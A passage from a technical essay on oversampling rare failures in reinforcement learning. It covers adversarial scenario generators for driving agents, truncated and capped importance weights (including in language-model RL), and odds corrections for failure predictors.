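| Simple rule-based adversary | 21.7% | 26.1% | 31.0% |

This is better evidence than CARRL's, because ADV-0 also performed better on recorded traffic and against three adversaries not used in its training. On recorded traffic, its agents completed 74 per cent of the route, compared with 69 per cent for agents trained without an adversary, so they did not avoid crashes by staying still. Retraining two planning systems with ADV-0 cut their crash rates by about a quarter, but slightly increased their penalty for departing from the target speed.

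Even so, results from a policy that crashes in 16 per cent of scenes are weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000. The experiments used 500 scenes chosen for their complex interactions, so "recorded traffic" here is harder than average traffic. In a further test on rare real scenes, when other vehicles could react, the near-miss rate was 63 per cent after ADV-0 training and 90 per cent after training without an adversary, but the paper gives no crash rates for this test.

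In a comparison using one of the six algorithms, the average crash rate was 25.5 per cent when ADV-0's adversary kept learning during training. It was 37.8 per cent when the generator was tuned only once, to the initial agent, which was worse than the 34.4 per cent for training with no adversary.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* and Wei and colleagues disagree about what the adversary's objective should be. The first argues that an adversary that targets only collisions overlooks failures such as leaving the road. When its adversary chose attacks by collisions alone, 57 per cent of the attacks caused a crash and 8 per cent caused another failure. When the adversary was zero-sum, using the agent's full return, the figures were 51 and 21 per cent. Agents trained against the zero-sum adversary also crashed less, in 24.0 per cent of tests against 27.0. Wei and colleagues did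 not test a zero-sum version of CARRL, so the available evidence slightly favours the zero-sum adversary, at least when something other than its objective keeps its behaviour plausible.

The ADV-0 paper also offers a guarantee for real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − [γ√2/(1 − γ)] · V_max · √KL,

where J_real and J_adv are the agent's average returns in real and adversarial traffic, V_max is the largest possible size of a value, and KL measures how far the adversary has moved from the original generator. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 140. Returns cannot lie outside the range from −V_max to V_max, so the bound says something only if KL is below about 0.0002. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million training steps.

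The proof also assumes that the original generator matches real traffic. Under that assumption, the bound is tightest when the adversary leaves the traffic unchanged. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer adversarial training to training on ordinary traffic, and the evidence for ADV-0 comes from its experiments.

### Choosing adversaries that resemble real crashes

How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary traffic may be a poor test of whether dangerous behaviour is realistic, because ordinary driving logs contain almost no crashes. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead used surveillance videos of real accidents. From about 1,000 videos they kept roughly 144 crashes, excluding unavoidable ones, and extracted the paths of 385 road users. They had already trained a neural network on a large set of everyday driving data to give similar behaviours similar representations,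 and they refined it with the crash data.

To create a dangerous scene, their method generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle and keeps the 6 that pass closest to the agent's recent trajectories. It then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. The researchers replaced the scoring rules in CAT and a related method, SEAL, with this one, and trained agents on 400 scenes with four runs per method.

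| Average over seven tests | Success | Crash | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Training with CAT cut the agent's crash rate by about 10 percentage points but raised the rate at which it left the road by almost as much. RCG reversed part of that increase and left the crash rate nearly unchanged. The headline improvement of 9.2 per cent is relative and corresponds to a rise of about 3 percentage points in the success rate.

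The gain was smaller on natural traffic. In ordinary recorded scenes, RCG raised success from 50.5 to 52.2 per cent with CAT and from 54.5 to 55.5 per cent with SEAL, while results varied by 4 to 6 points between training runs. In harder recorded scenes, it raised success by about 4 points with CAT but did not help with SEAL. The largest gain was against GOOSE, an adversary that neither version had trained on, where SEAL's success rate rose from 39.2 to 46.0 per cent. Agents trained without any adversary scored 41.0 per cent, so part of that gain only made up for damage from the original SEAL training. Stoler and colleagues give crash rates only as averages over all seven tests and do not report speeds, so the results do not show whether crashes in ordinary traffic became rarer or how much efficiency the agents lost.

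RCG's scenes were also less severe than those of the methods it modified. Tested agents succeeded in 39 per cent of scenes from CAT with RCG, compared with 32 per cent of scenes from CAT alone, but agents trained on the milder scenes drove better. The number of crashes a generator causes is therefore not a reliable measure of its value for training.

### What replaces the importance weight

Calculating an importance weight requires both the natural probability p and the training probability q, and adversarial methods usually provide neither. A search that returns a single adversarial layout does not give q, and no one knows p for that arrangement of walls. CARRL's sensor attacks come from an optimiser that uses the policy's own network, so they may have no natural frequency. Comparison with recorded crashes, as in RCG, can show what dangerous driving looks like but not how often it happens.

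A likelihood penalty, as in adaptive stress testing, keeps some information about p but does not keep the frequencies natural. Suppose the yard's adversary follows ADV-0's formula against a vehicle that always drives fast, with the 5,000 penalty. Driving slowly still returns 9.

| Temperature τ | Ice frequency in training | Average training return, fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 9.2 |
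| 5,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 68 | −64 |
| 500 | 7 in 10 | −3,457 |

Below a temperature of about 7,200, the training data wrongly favours driving slowly. The vehicle would not necessarily settle on that, because ice does not affect a slow vehicle and the adversary would then return to the natural frequency. At a temperature of 1,000, the vehicle and the adversary balance when the vehicle drives fast in about 14 per cent of crossings, although it should drive fast in all of them.

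Importance weights can be computed when the generator assigns probabilities to its paths. ADV-0 trains its adversary using the ratio of the updated generator's probabilities to the original's. The inverse of this ratio would be the weight for a path drawn from the updated generator, provided that the original generator represents natural traffic well. A full weight would also have to account for the later choice among the proposed paths. ADV-0 does not apply such weights to the agent's updates, so the agent learns from events at the frequencies the adversary produces.

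A budget limits how much the adversary can do within an episode, but not how many episodes it can attack. CARRL's adversary, for example, can use its five attacks in every episode. To make attacks rare across episodes, the designer would have to cap the share of episodes that contain one, and choosing that cap requires an estimate of the natural frequency.

A fixed share of natural episodes keeps ordinary driving in the training data. This seems to matter, because the version of CARRL trained on unlimited attacks performed poorly when there were no attacks. But the fixed share does little to correct the agent's estimate of risk. If half the yard's episodes are natural and the adversary puts ice in the other half, ice appears in half of all crossings. To keep fast driving the better choice without weights, the designer could let the adversary add ice to only about 1 episode in 10,000, and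 an adversary used that rarely would hardly be worth including.

As with other oversampling, changing how often a hazard appears does no harm if the right response stays the same. For example, a driver should brake when another car cuts in, however rarely that happens. But if an adversary finds that the vehicle crashes on invisible ice, the designer can add ice to the simulator as an explicit setting, estimate how often it forms, and return to weighted training for that hazard.

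## What capping the importance weights does to rare events

Designers who reweight their training data usually cap the weights, because a few huge ones can dominate an update. Suppose ice is a hundred times rarer in the simulator than in the real yard. Each icy crossing then has a weight of 100, and a crash with the 20,000 penalty enters the average as −2,000,000. One such crash can undo much of what a neural network has learned from thousands of ordinary crossings.

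Truncation replaces every weight above a cap c with c. With c = 10, the crash counts as −200,000, and the variance that crashes add to the estimate falls by a factor of 100.

### The effective probability of an outcome

With exact weights, an outcome with natural probability p and training frequency q contributes q · (p/q) = p times its return to the average. With a cap, it contributes

q · min(p/q, c) = min(p, cq)

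times its return. The agent therefore learns as if the outcome's probability were the smaller of p and cq. This discounts every outcome that the proposal undersamples by more than a factor of c and leaves all the others alone.

Failures that the designer has oversampled have weights below 1, so no ordinary cap touches them. With ice in 1 training episode in 10, the weights are 0.001 and 1.11. Even a cap of 1 would only raise the effective frequency of ice from 0.0001 to about 0.00011. (The exponent β in prioritised replay is different, because it moves every weight towards 1.)

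A lower limit on the weights can instead make oversampled events count for more than their natural frequency. If no weight may fall below b, an outcome counts with probability max(p, bq). With CeSoR's lower limit of 1/5, ice that appears in 1 of every 10 training episodes would count as if its probability were 0.02, 200 times its natural frequency.

When a cap lowers some of the weights, the effective probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing share counts as episodes with a return of zero. Self-normalisation avoids this by dividing the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, advises applying the cap to both sums. Normalising makes the effective probabilities add up to 1 again, but the capped episodes still count for too little relative to the others. It also adds some bias in small samples, because it divides one noisy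 sum by another.

### A hazard the search missed

Suppose a failure search has concentrated the simulator on the corner by the loading dock, and ice now appears in only 1 training crossing in a million. With p = 0.0001, q = 0.000001 and c = 10, ice is counted as if its frequency were 0.00001, so driving fast appears to return 9.8 instead of the true 8.0. The break-even frequency for the 20,000 penalty is about 0.00005, so the vehicle wrongly drives fast. The cap would have to be at least about 50 for the average to favour driving slowly.

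In a run of a million fast crossings, the capped estimate nevertheless has the lower mean squared error, at about 3.3 compared with 4 for the uncapped estimate. Nearly all of the capped estimate's error comes from bias, while all of the uncapped estimate's error comes from noise. Without the cap, slow driving scores better whenever the run includes any icy crossings, which happens 63 per cent of the time. With the cap, it scores better only when the run includes at least five, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Choosing the cap by mean squared error can therefore lead a designer to a worse decision.

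### Oversampled gusts over a long crossing

Capping the weights can also make a hazard look too common. In the 100-step gust example, where the designer raises the probability of a gust from 0.0001 to 0.1 per step, crossings with no gust and crossings with one gust both have weights above the cap of 10, so capping gives them the same weight.

| Gusts in the crossing | Natural probability | Training frequency | Exact weight | Effective probability, c = 10 |
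| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.990 | 0.000027 | 37,000 | 0.00027 |
| One | 0.0099 | 0.00030 | 34 | 0.0030 |
| Two | 0.000049 | 0.0016 | 0.03 | 0.000049 |

The true odds of one gust against none are about 1 to 100. The cap gives both kinds of crossing the same weight, so the odds stay as they are in the training data, about 11 to 1. After normalisation, about 92 per cent of crossings appear to contain a gust, compared with 1 per cent naturally. The proposal undersamples safe crossings here, so the cap gives them too little weight and the agent becomes over-cautious.

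Self-normalised weights without a cap do not solve this in practice. Many batches contain no gust-free crossing, and in those batches the normalised average depends almost entirely on the one or two crossings with the fewest gusts.

### The case for accepting the bias

Ionides makes the best case for capping the weights. An estimate that uses exact weights can have infinite variance. Capping the weights at c limits the variance of an estimate from n samples to c · E[f²]/n, where E[f²] is the average squared return under the natural distribution. If the cap rises with n, but more slowly than n, bias and variance both shrink to zero. He recommends a cap of √n as a general rule.

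He tested the √n cap on a bell-shaped target distribution with a proposal that was too narrow and rarely sampled the target's tails. With 1,000 samples, the √n cap came close to the best cap that could be chosen by someone who knew the answer. When he varied the sample size, a cap of n^0.25 was too strict, so its bias dominated in large samples, while a cap of n^0.75 removed too little variance. The √n cap also worked well in a model of cholera epidemics, where a good proposal was hard to construct.

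He assumes that, with a reasonable proposal, the largest weights will fall on outcomes where the quantity of interest is small, so capping them loses little. Rare catastrophes can violate this assumption, as in the missed-ice example, where the largest weight falls on the largest loss.

Ionides also notes that bias matters less when the goal is to find the best option and the bias is about the same for all of them. In the yard, however, the cap adds 1.8 to the apparent return of driving fast and almost nothing to that of driving slowly. In general, when a proposal undersamples a hazard, a cap inflates the apparent return of actions whose true return the hazard lowers.

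### Caps on policy ratios: V-trace, Retrace and PPO

Most caps in reinforcement learning limit a different ratio, π(a|s)/μ(a|s), which compares an action's probability under a newer policy π with its probability under the older policy μ that collected the data. An episode's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, shows that the transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. By contrast, adding ice to the simulator changes the environment's probabilities and leaves the policy the same.

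Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced V-trace for a system in which many machines collect data with slightly outdated copies of the policy. V-trace multiplies each temporal-difference error by min(ρ̄, π/μ). It also passes errors back to earlier steps, using products of a second set of ratios capped at c̄. Only the first cap changes what the algorithm learns. With values stored in a table, it converges to the value of a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to

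min(ρ̄ μ(a|s), π(a|s)),

which is the effective-probability formula applied to actions. The second cap affects only the speed of learning.

Suppose the old policy drove slowly in 1 per cent of crossings and the new one does so in half. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace evaluates a policy that drives slowly about 2 per cent of the time. Under the 20,000 penalty, V-trace would estimate a return of about 8.0 instead of 8.5. This bias usually fades, because the machines fetch the latest policy before each new stretch of data, which brings the ratios back towards 1. Environment ratios don't move back towards 1 in this way, because a simulator that undersamples ice keeps doing so however long the agent trains.

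*Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) introduces Retrace, an algorithm that avoids even the temporary bias. Retrace learns action values and caps the ratios at 1, but it uses the capped ratios only to scale how much later errors change earlier estimates. When the action values are correct, each of these errors averages zero whatever earlier weight multiplies it, so the caps do not change the solution.

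Retrace takes transitions as the environment produces them, so in a simulator with too much ice it would learn values that are correct only for that amount of ice. But the designer could adapt the argument to handle the gusts by applying the exact environment weight to each step's learning target and capping only the products that carry errors backwards. A single step's weight is either 0.001 or 1.11, so it needs no cap. With values stored in a table, the solution would still be correct for the natural frequency of gusts.

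PPO's clipping works differently again. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where r is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, and A is the advantage, or how much better the result was than expected. The clip function replaces r by the nearer end of the range when r lies outside it. With ε = 0.2, once training has cut the probability of driving fast from 0.5 to below 0.4, a crash in that batch has no further effect on the policy. PPO therefore does not reduce the size of the crash or change how common it appears. It stops the gradient once the policy has moved far enough, and the size of the penalty does not extend that limit.

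Clipping helps keep training stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. But a designer must apply environment weights outside the clip. If r were multiplied by an icy crossing's weight of 0.001 before clipping, the product would be far below the lower limit of 0.8. Because a crash has a negative advantage, its gradient would then be zero, and every oversampled crash would drop out of the update.

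### Truncated corrections in language-model training

Capped weights became common in language-model training in 2025 and 2026, again for policy ratios. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and in reinforcement learning each token is an action. One program, the inference engine, generates the answers quickly, and another, the training engine, computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that even with the same parameters, the two engines can assign very different probabilities to the same token, in extreme cases 1 and 0. They correct for this by weighting each token by the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's, and capping the weight. Several widely used training frameworks have adopted this correction.

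Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show where the bias of such a cap falls. If p is the training engine's probability for a token, the weight is

p + (1 − p)·e^ε,

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Suppose e^ε = 5. A token with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 4.2 and one with p = 0.95 gets 1.2, so a fixed cap of 2 cuts the first by more than half and leaves the second alone. Because ε varies about equally at all levels of confidence, Yu and colleagues instead use the cap 1 + λ(1 − p), with λ = 2.3. The two tokens then have caps of 2.84 and about 1.12. They call this method calibrated importance sampling.

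They trained three models on school mathematics problems, with three runs per method.

| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap per token | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Cap on the product over an answer | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
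| Dropping tokens outside a range | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

These results show no clear advantage for a fixed cap over exact weights. The fixed cap scored about half a point higher on two models and a point lower on the third, where its results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. Which tokens the cap affected mattered much more. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, but accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent, from 28.9 per cent before training. With the calibrated cap, adding a lower limit on the weights reduced accuracy to 6.0 per cent.

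Some methods reject samples with large weights instead of truncating them. An outcome with p > cq then has an effective probability of zero, so the missed ice would disappear from the average. Li recommends rejection when the samples with the largest weights are likely to be garbage. That assumption may be sensible for a numerical fault between two engines, but it would be a poor one for crashes.

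The cap can also apply either to each token's weight or to the product of the weights over the whole answer. Li and Liu (2025) argue that correcting tokens separately introduces too much bias when the mismatch is large, and that exact weights for whole answers are unbiased but their variance can grow exponentially with length. Capping the product also penalises long answers. In Li's example, an average ratio of 1.1 per token gives a product of 2.6 after 10 tokens and nearly 13,800 after 100.

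Studies disagree on whether these corrections are enough. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared them with training in which the engines agreed, and found that truncating token weights and rejecting some whole answers came close to matching that training. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse. Neither result concerns rare failures in an environment.

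In *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell estimate a robot's real performance by weighting each simulated state by how often it occurs in reality relative to the simulator. They expect these weights to be close to 1 because the simulator resembles the real world, but oversampling deliberately moves them away from 1. Their error bound also assumes a fixed maximum weight. This maximum acts as a cap, since the method can't fully represent a state that the simulator undersamples by more than that factor.

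### Choosing a cap and checking what it removes

The most reliable remedy is to include natural episodes. If a share m of training episodes is natural, no combined weight exceeds 1/m, so a cap of 1/m lowers none of them. With one tenth natural episodes and a cap of c = 10, the missed ice gets a weight of about 9 and a gust-free crossing just under 10, so both keep their full probabilities. But ice would still appear in only about 1 training crossing in 92,000, so a designer who knows about it should raise its frequency instead.

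A cap that rises with the sample size also helps with the ice. After a million crossings, when the first icy one is expected, the √n cap is 1,000, well above the weight of 100. But n should count crossings over the whole training run. If it counted only a batch of 1,000, the cap would be about 32, giving ice an effective frequency of 0.000032, which is below the break-even frequency. Averaging over many batches reduces noise but not this bias, which is the same in every batch. For the gusts, the √n cap would not reach 37,000 until about 1.4 billion crossings, so the designer needs a better proposal.

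Common diagnostics can miss the problem. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a guide to a training framework, lists the share of samples that the cap affects and the effective sample size as quantities to log. For the missed ice, the cap affects one sample in a million, and the effective sample size looks excellent. Separate logs of the weight the cap removes from episodes with and without the hazard are more informative.

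| Long-run value, c = 10 | Missed ice | Oversampled gusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective sample size before the cap | 99% of episodes | 1 in 37,000 |
| Weight removed from episodes with the hazard | 90% | 70% |
| Weight removed from other episodes | 0% | 99.97% |

The agent will underestimate the hazard if capping removes a larger fraction of the weight on failures than of the weight on other outcomes, and overestimate it if the reverse is true. The designer should compute the effective sample size before applying the cap, because capping makes the weights more equal, which usually inflates the effective sample size.

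Ionides estimates the bias as the average of min(c − w, 0)·f over the sample, where w is the exact weight and f the return. If a million fast crossings include one crash on ice, the estimate is (10 − 100) × (−20,000)/1,000,000 = 1.8, which equals the true bias. Subtracting it from the apparent 9.8 reverses the decision. But Ionides warns that the bias is hardest to estimate where truncation matters most, and a sample with no icy crossings gives an estimate of zero.

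The average weight before capping should be close to 1, and a much lower average can show that a batch is missing common outcomes. In a typical batch of gusty crossings, the average is below 0.05 because the batch lacks the gust-free crossings that should carry nearly all the weight. The average barely changes when a rare outcome is missing, and for the missed ice it is 0.9999.

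## How inflated failure frequencies distort risk estimates, and how to correct them

Altered failure frequencies often don't need correcting, and a designer should check whether they do before using importance weights, because the weights add noise and capping them adds bias.

### Which oversampling needs correcting

Suppose 1 in 50 crossings normally passes the blind corner by the loading dock, but the designer sends half of all training crossings past it. Because the vehicle can detect the corner, the extra visits make its value estimate there more precise without biasing it.

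This requires a model flexible enough to distinguish the situations. Suppose the true return is 4 from the corner and 10 from everywhere else, but a small network gives both the same estimate. With squared error, the estimate settles at 9.88 on natural crossings and at 7 on the altered ones, just as it would if the camera didn't show the corner.

Oversampling chance outcomes or hidden conditions shifts the estimated values, however flexible the model is. In the yard with the 5,000 penalty, an agent that learns without weights estimates the return of driving fast as 10 − 5,010q, where q is the training frequency of ice. Even if only 1 training episode in 1,000 has ice, the estimate falls from the correct 9.5 to 5.0. This is below the 9 for driving slowly, so the agent wrongly learns to drive slowly.

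Jiang and colleagues state the general condition. Let θ be the hidden condition and τ the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The value of policy π after that history is

V(π|τ) = Σ P(θ|τ) · V(π|τ, θ), with P(θ|τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ|θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. The training frequencies enter only through P(θ). If the history leaves just one value of θ possible, changing P(θ) has no effect, provided training never sets the probability of a natural condition to zero. If doubt remains, the values can shift, and the shift does damage when it changes the best policy after some history.

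Value estimates can be badly wrong and still lead to the right actions. In the earlier example, the wheels slip in every icy crossing and in 1 dry crossing in 1,000. If training has ice in 1 episode in 10, the chance of ice after a slip rises from 9 to 99 per cent, and the estimated return of carrying on fast falls from about −445 to about −4,955. With or without the extra ice, the right choice is to slow down after a slip and to drive fast otherwise, since no slip means no ice.

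Now suppose the wheels slip in only 9 out of 10 icy crossings. When they don't slip, the chance of ice is about 1 in 100,000 naturally and 1 in 91 in training. The training figure is above the break-even frequency of about 1 in 5,000, so the vehicle learns to drive slowly whenever it feels no slip, which is nearly always.

### The odds correction for a failure predictor

A failure predictor trained on too many failures gives readings that are too high. If the designer has changed only how common failures are, and failures and non-failures each look the same as before, the change is a prior shift, and a simple formula undoes it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves it for two classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a version for any number. For failures, it is

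corrected odds = predicted odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)],

where the odds of an event with probability f are f/(1 − f), and p and q are the natural and training frequencies of failure.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of failure after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more common the observation is before a failure than before a safe outcome. Adding failures to the data changes the first factor but not the second, so the designer can correct the predicted odds by dividing them by the odds of failure in the training data and multiplying by the natural odds.

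With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.0009.

| Predictor's reading | Corrected probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.47 |

The correction never changes the order of the readings, so a designer can leave them uncorrected and move the threshold for action instead. If the predictor estimates the chance that a fast crossing would crash, then with the 5,000 penalty the vehicle should slow down when the corrected probability exceeds about 0.0002, which corresponds to a raw reading of 0.18. With the 20,000 penalty, the raw threshold is about 0.05. A raw threshold of 0.5 would let the vehicle cross fast at more than four times the break-even risk for the smaller penalty.

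Elkan recommends this approach for cost-sensitive decisions in general. The designer trains on the data as given, then works out the best decision from the estimated probability and the costs, instead of rebalancing the data until a standard classifier behaves as desired.

### How large the distortion is in clinical prediction

Clinical researchers have measured this distortion directly. The illnesses they predict are often rare, so modellers commonly rebalance the training data until half the cases are positive. They duplicate positive cases, discard negative ones, or use SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones.

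van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each, using logistic regression. They measured the calibration intercept, the number that has to be added to the log-odds of every prediction to remove its average bias. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. When 1 per cent of patients had the illness, the median intercept was close to 0 without rebalancing and −4.5 or lower with it, so the rebalanced models overstated the odds by a factor of at least 90.

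The odds formula predicts almost exactly this. Going from 1 per cent to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by 99, which corresponds to an intercept of −4.6. Prior shift therefore explains nearly all of the average bias, and refitting the intercept on the original data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The one exception was a model with 24 predictors, for which undersampling left only about 25 patients with the illness and 25 without it. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, duplication also made the predictions too extreme in both directions, which refitting the intercept does not correct.

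The rebalanced models were no better at ranking patients by risk. In a case study on ovarian tumours, 20 per cent of which were malignant, rebalancing made the model detect more of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the original model's threshold did the same. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, using a rebalanced model to choose whom to treat was worse than treating nobody, once the harm of unnecessary treatment was included.

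Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. Rebalancing did not improve the ranking of patients, and it raised the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Such damage can go unnoticed when studies don't report a measure of calibration, and none of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports one.

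These results are strong evidence against using raw readings, but weaker evidence against oversampling failures in a simulator. A simulator that produces a thousand new crashes adds information, whereas duplicating a patient's record adds none about the illness. An agent that sees only natural episodes may also have no crashes to learn from. This shortage is less severe in clinical datasets, since even the rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' study, low blood sugar in intensive care, occurred in 1.85 per cent of cases.

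### When the odds correction fails

A failure search changes which failures appear in the training data, as well as how many. Suppose half of all crossings start at the yard's north gate and half at the south gate, and driving fast from either gate leads to a crash once in 10,000 crossings. An adversary finds crashes more easily from the north gate, so 90 per cent of the failures in the training data start there. Failures make up a tenth of that data, and the safe crossings are split evenly between the gates.

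| Start | Predictor's reading | After the odds correction | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North gate | 0.17 | 0.00018 | 0.0001 |
| South gate | 0.022 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

The corrected readings are right on average, but they make the south gate look five times safer than it is. With the 20,000 penalty, the vehicle would wrongly drive fast from there. The designer can fix this by treating crashes from the two gates as separate classes and using the version of the formula for several classes. The predictor then gives a probability for each class, and the designer multiplies each probability by the ratio p/q for that class and rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires a natural frequency for every kind of failure, and it cannot help with a kind that the search never found.

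Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula failed on real data. When he applied it to gradient-boosted decision trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets, the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies on held-out data, cut the error to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the formula failed because SMOTE's artificial cases differ from real ones, which breaks the formula's assumption.

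Another plausible explanation for the experiment's result is that the trees' readings had shifted only slightly, so the full correction pushed them too far down. Gradient boosting had a calibration error of 0.082 before any resampling, so most of the 0.090 did not come from altered frequencies. The trees also seem to have absorbed little of the change in frequency. In the most unbalanced dataset, where 1.4 per cent of cases were positive, a model that had fully adopted SMOTE's 50 per cent would have had a large error, but the error averaged over two types of tree model was only 0.019. A designer should therefore check the readings against natural data before and after the correction, even when q is known exactly.

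The formula also requires p. When nobody knows it, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from new cases without knowing their outcomes:

1. Start by assuming that p equals q.
2. Correct every reading with the current value of p.
3. Take the average of the corrected readings as the new value of p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p stops changing.

In one experiment, a neural network trained on two equally common classes was tested on sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up 10 per cent. The procedure estimated that class's frequency at 14.7 per cent on average. Correcting the network's outputs with the estimated frequency raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent using the true frequency. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, an error of several percentage points would make the estimate useless.

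If the ice is invisible, the procedure's estimate never changes. Every crossing looks the same, so every reading is 0.1, and the corrected readings also average 0.1. The procedure would report ice in 1 crossing in 10 however rare it was. Counting crashes or measuring ice in natural episodes is slower but works.

Correcting a predictor also does not fix a policy that learned from the wrong frequencies. With the 5,000 penalty, a corrected predictor will estimate the risk of a fast crossing as 0.0001, but a vehicle that trained on too much ice will still drive slowly. For a single decision, the designer can recompute the average return of driving fast (9.5) and override the policy. In a longer task, each value estimate also depends on the agent's later choices, which it learned from the wrong frequencies too. The designer then has to correct the training data or the updates and train again.

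### Keeping natural odds during training

The simplest way to prevent the problem is to oversample only the features the agent can observe, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding. An automatic curriculum, such as prioritised level replay, selects these features for each level, and the simulator draws the hidden ones at their natural frequencies.

The test used a game in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and must eat an apple or a banana in the last one. The level determines which fruit is correct, but the agent cannot see which it is. The apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in the other 30 per cent and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the apple therefore gives an average reward of 2.1, and always choosing the banana gives 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is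 correct in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77 per cent, so a fairly small change in the training frequency changes which fruit is the better choice.

| Training method, 200 million steps | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Random levels at natural frequencies | Average return levelled off at about 1.0, because the agent struggled to get through the rooms |
| Prioritised level replay | Lowest return of the three; the share of apple levels swung widely, so the better fruit kept changing |
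| Prioritised level replay with naive grounding | Solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana |

The swings occur because, once the agent settles on one fruit, its regret is highest in levels where the other fruit is correct, and the curriculum then selects more of those levels. Uncorrected replay did less harm in other tests, where the apple was correct in 50 or 30 per cent of levels, further from the 77 per cent threshold.

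Naive grounding costs nothing in this game, because the correct fruit affects only the final reward. On an icy road, ice changes what happens throughout the episode, and a driver needs practice at recovering from slides. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose the ice but corrects what the agent learns from it. In their car-racing version, training on a selected track works as follows:

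1. The agent drives on a track chosen by the curriculum, with the ice the curriculum has put there.
2. At each step, the algorithm uses the ice on the tiles driven so far to compute how likely ice is on the remaining tiles under natural frequencies.
3. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all the unvisited tiles with that probability.
4. The agent acts in the second simulator, and the algorithm trains on the reward and next state that result there. The episode itself continues on the original track.

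The proportion of icy tiles varies from track to track, with a natural average of 1 in 16. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the expected proportion on the rest of the track is

(1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋).

If 8 of the first 20 tiles were icy, this is 9/36, or 25 per cent. The curriculum may have put ice on 40 per cent of the track, but the agent learns from a next tile that is icy 25 per cent of the time, as it would be on natural tracks with the same beginning. The agent meets such beginnings more often than it naturally would, but what follows them occurs at its natural frequency. SAMPLR therefore makes oversampling a hidden condition as harmless as extra visits to the blind corner.

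This correction cannot give the agent more crashes to learn from if ice in the yard leaves no trace before a crash. The probability of ice given the history would then always be 1 in 10,000, and the second simulator would produce ice at that rate however many icy crossings the curriculum chose. Importance weights suit this case better because they keep the extra crashes in the data and reduce how much each one counts.

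### Results on icy tracks

In the driving experiment, the ice was invisible to the agent and had no friction, so the car could not brake or accelerate on icy tiles. Jiang and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps and tested it on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. An agent scores higher by covering more of the track in less time, and the table gives average scores over ten training runs.

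| Ice in the test | Random sampling | Uncorrected level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural rates | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
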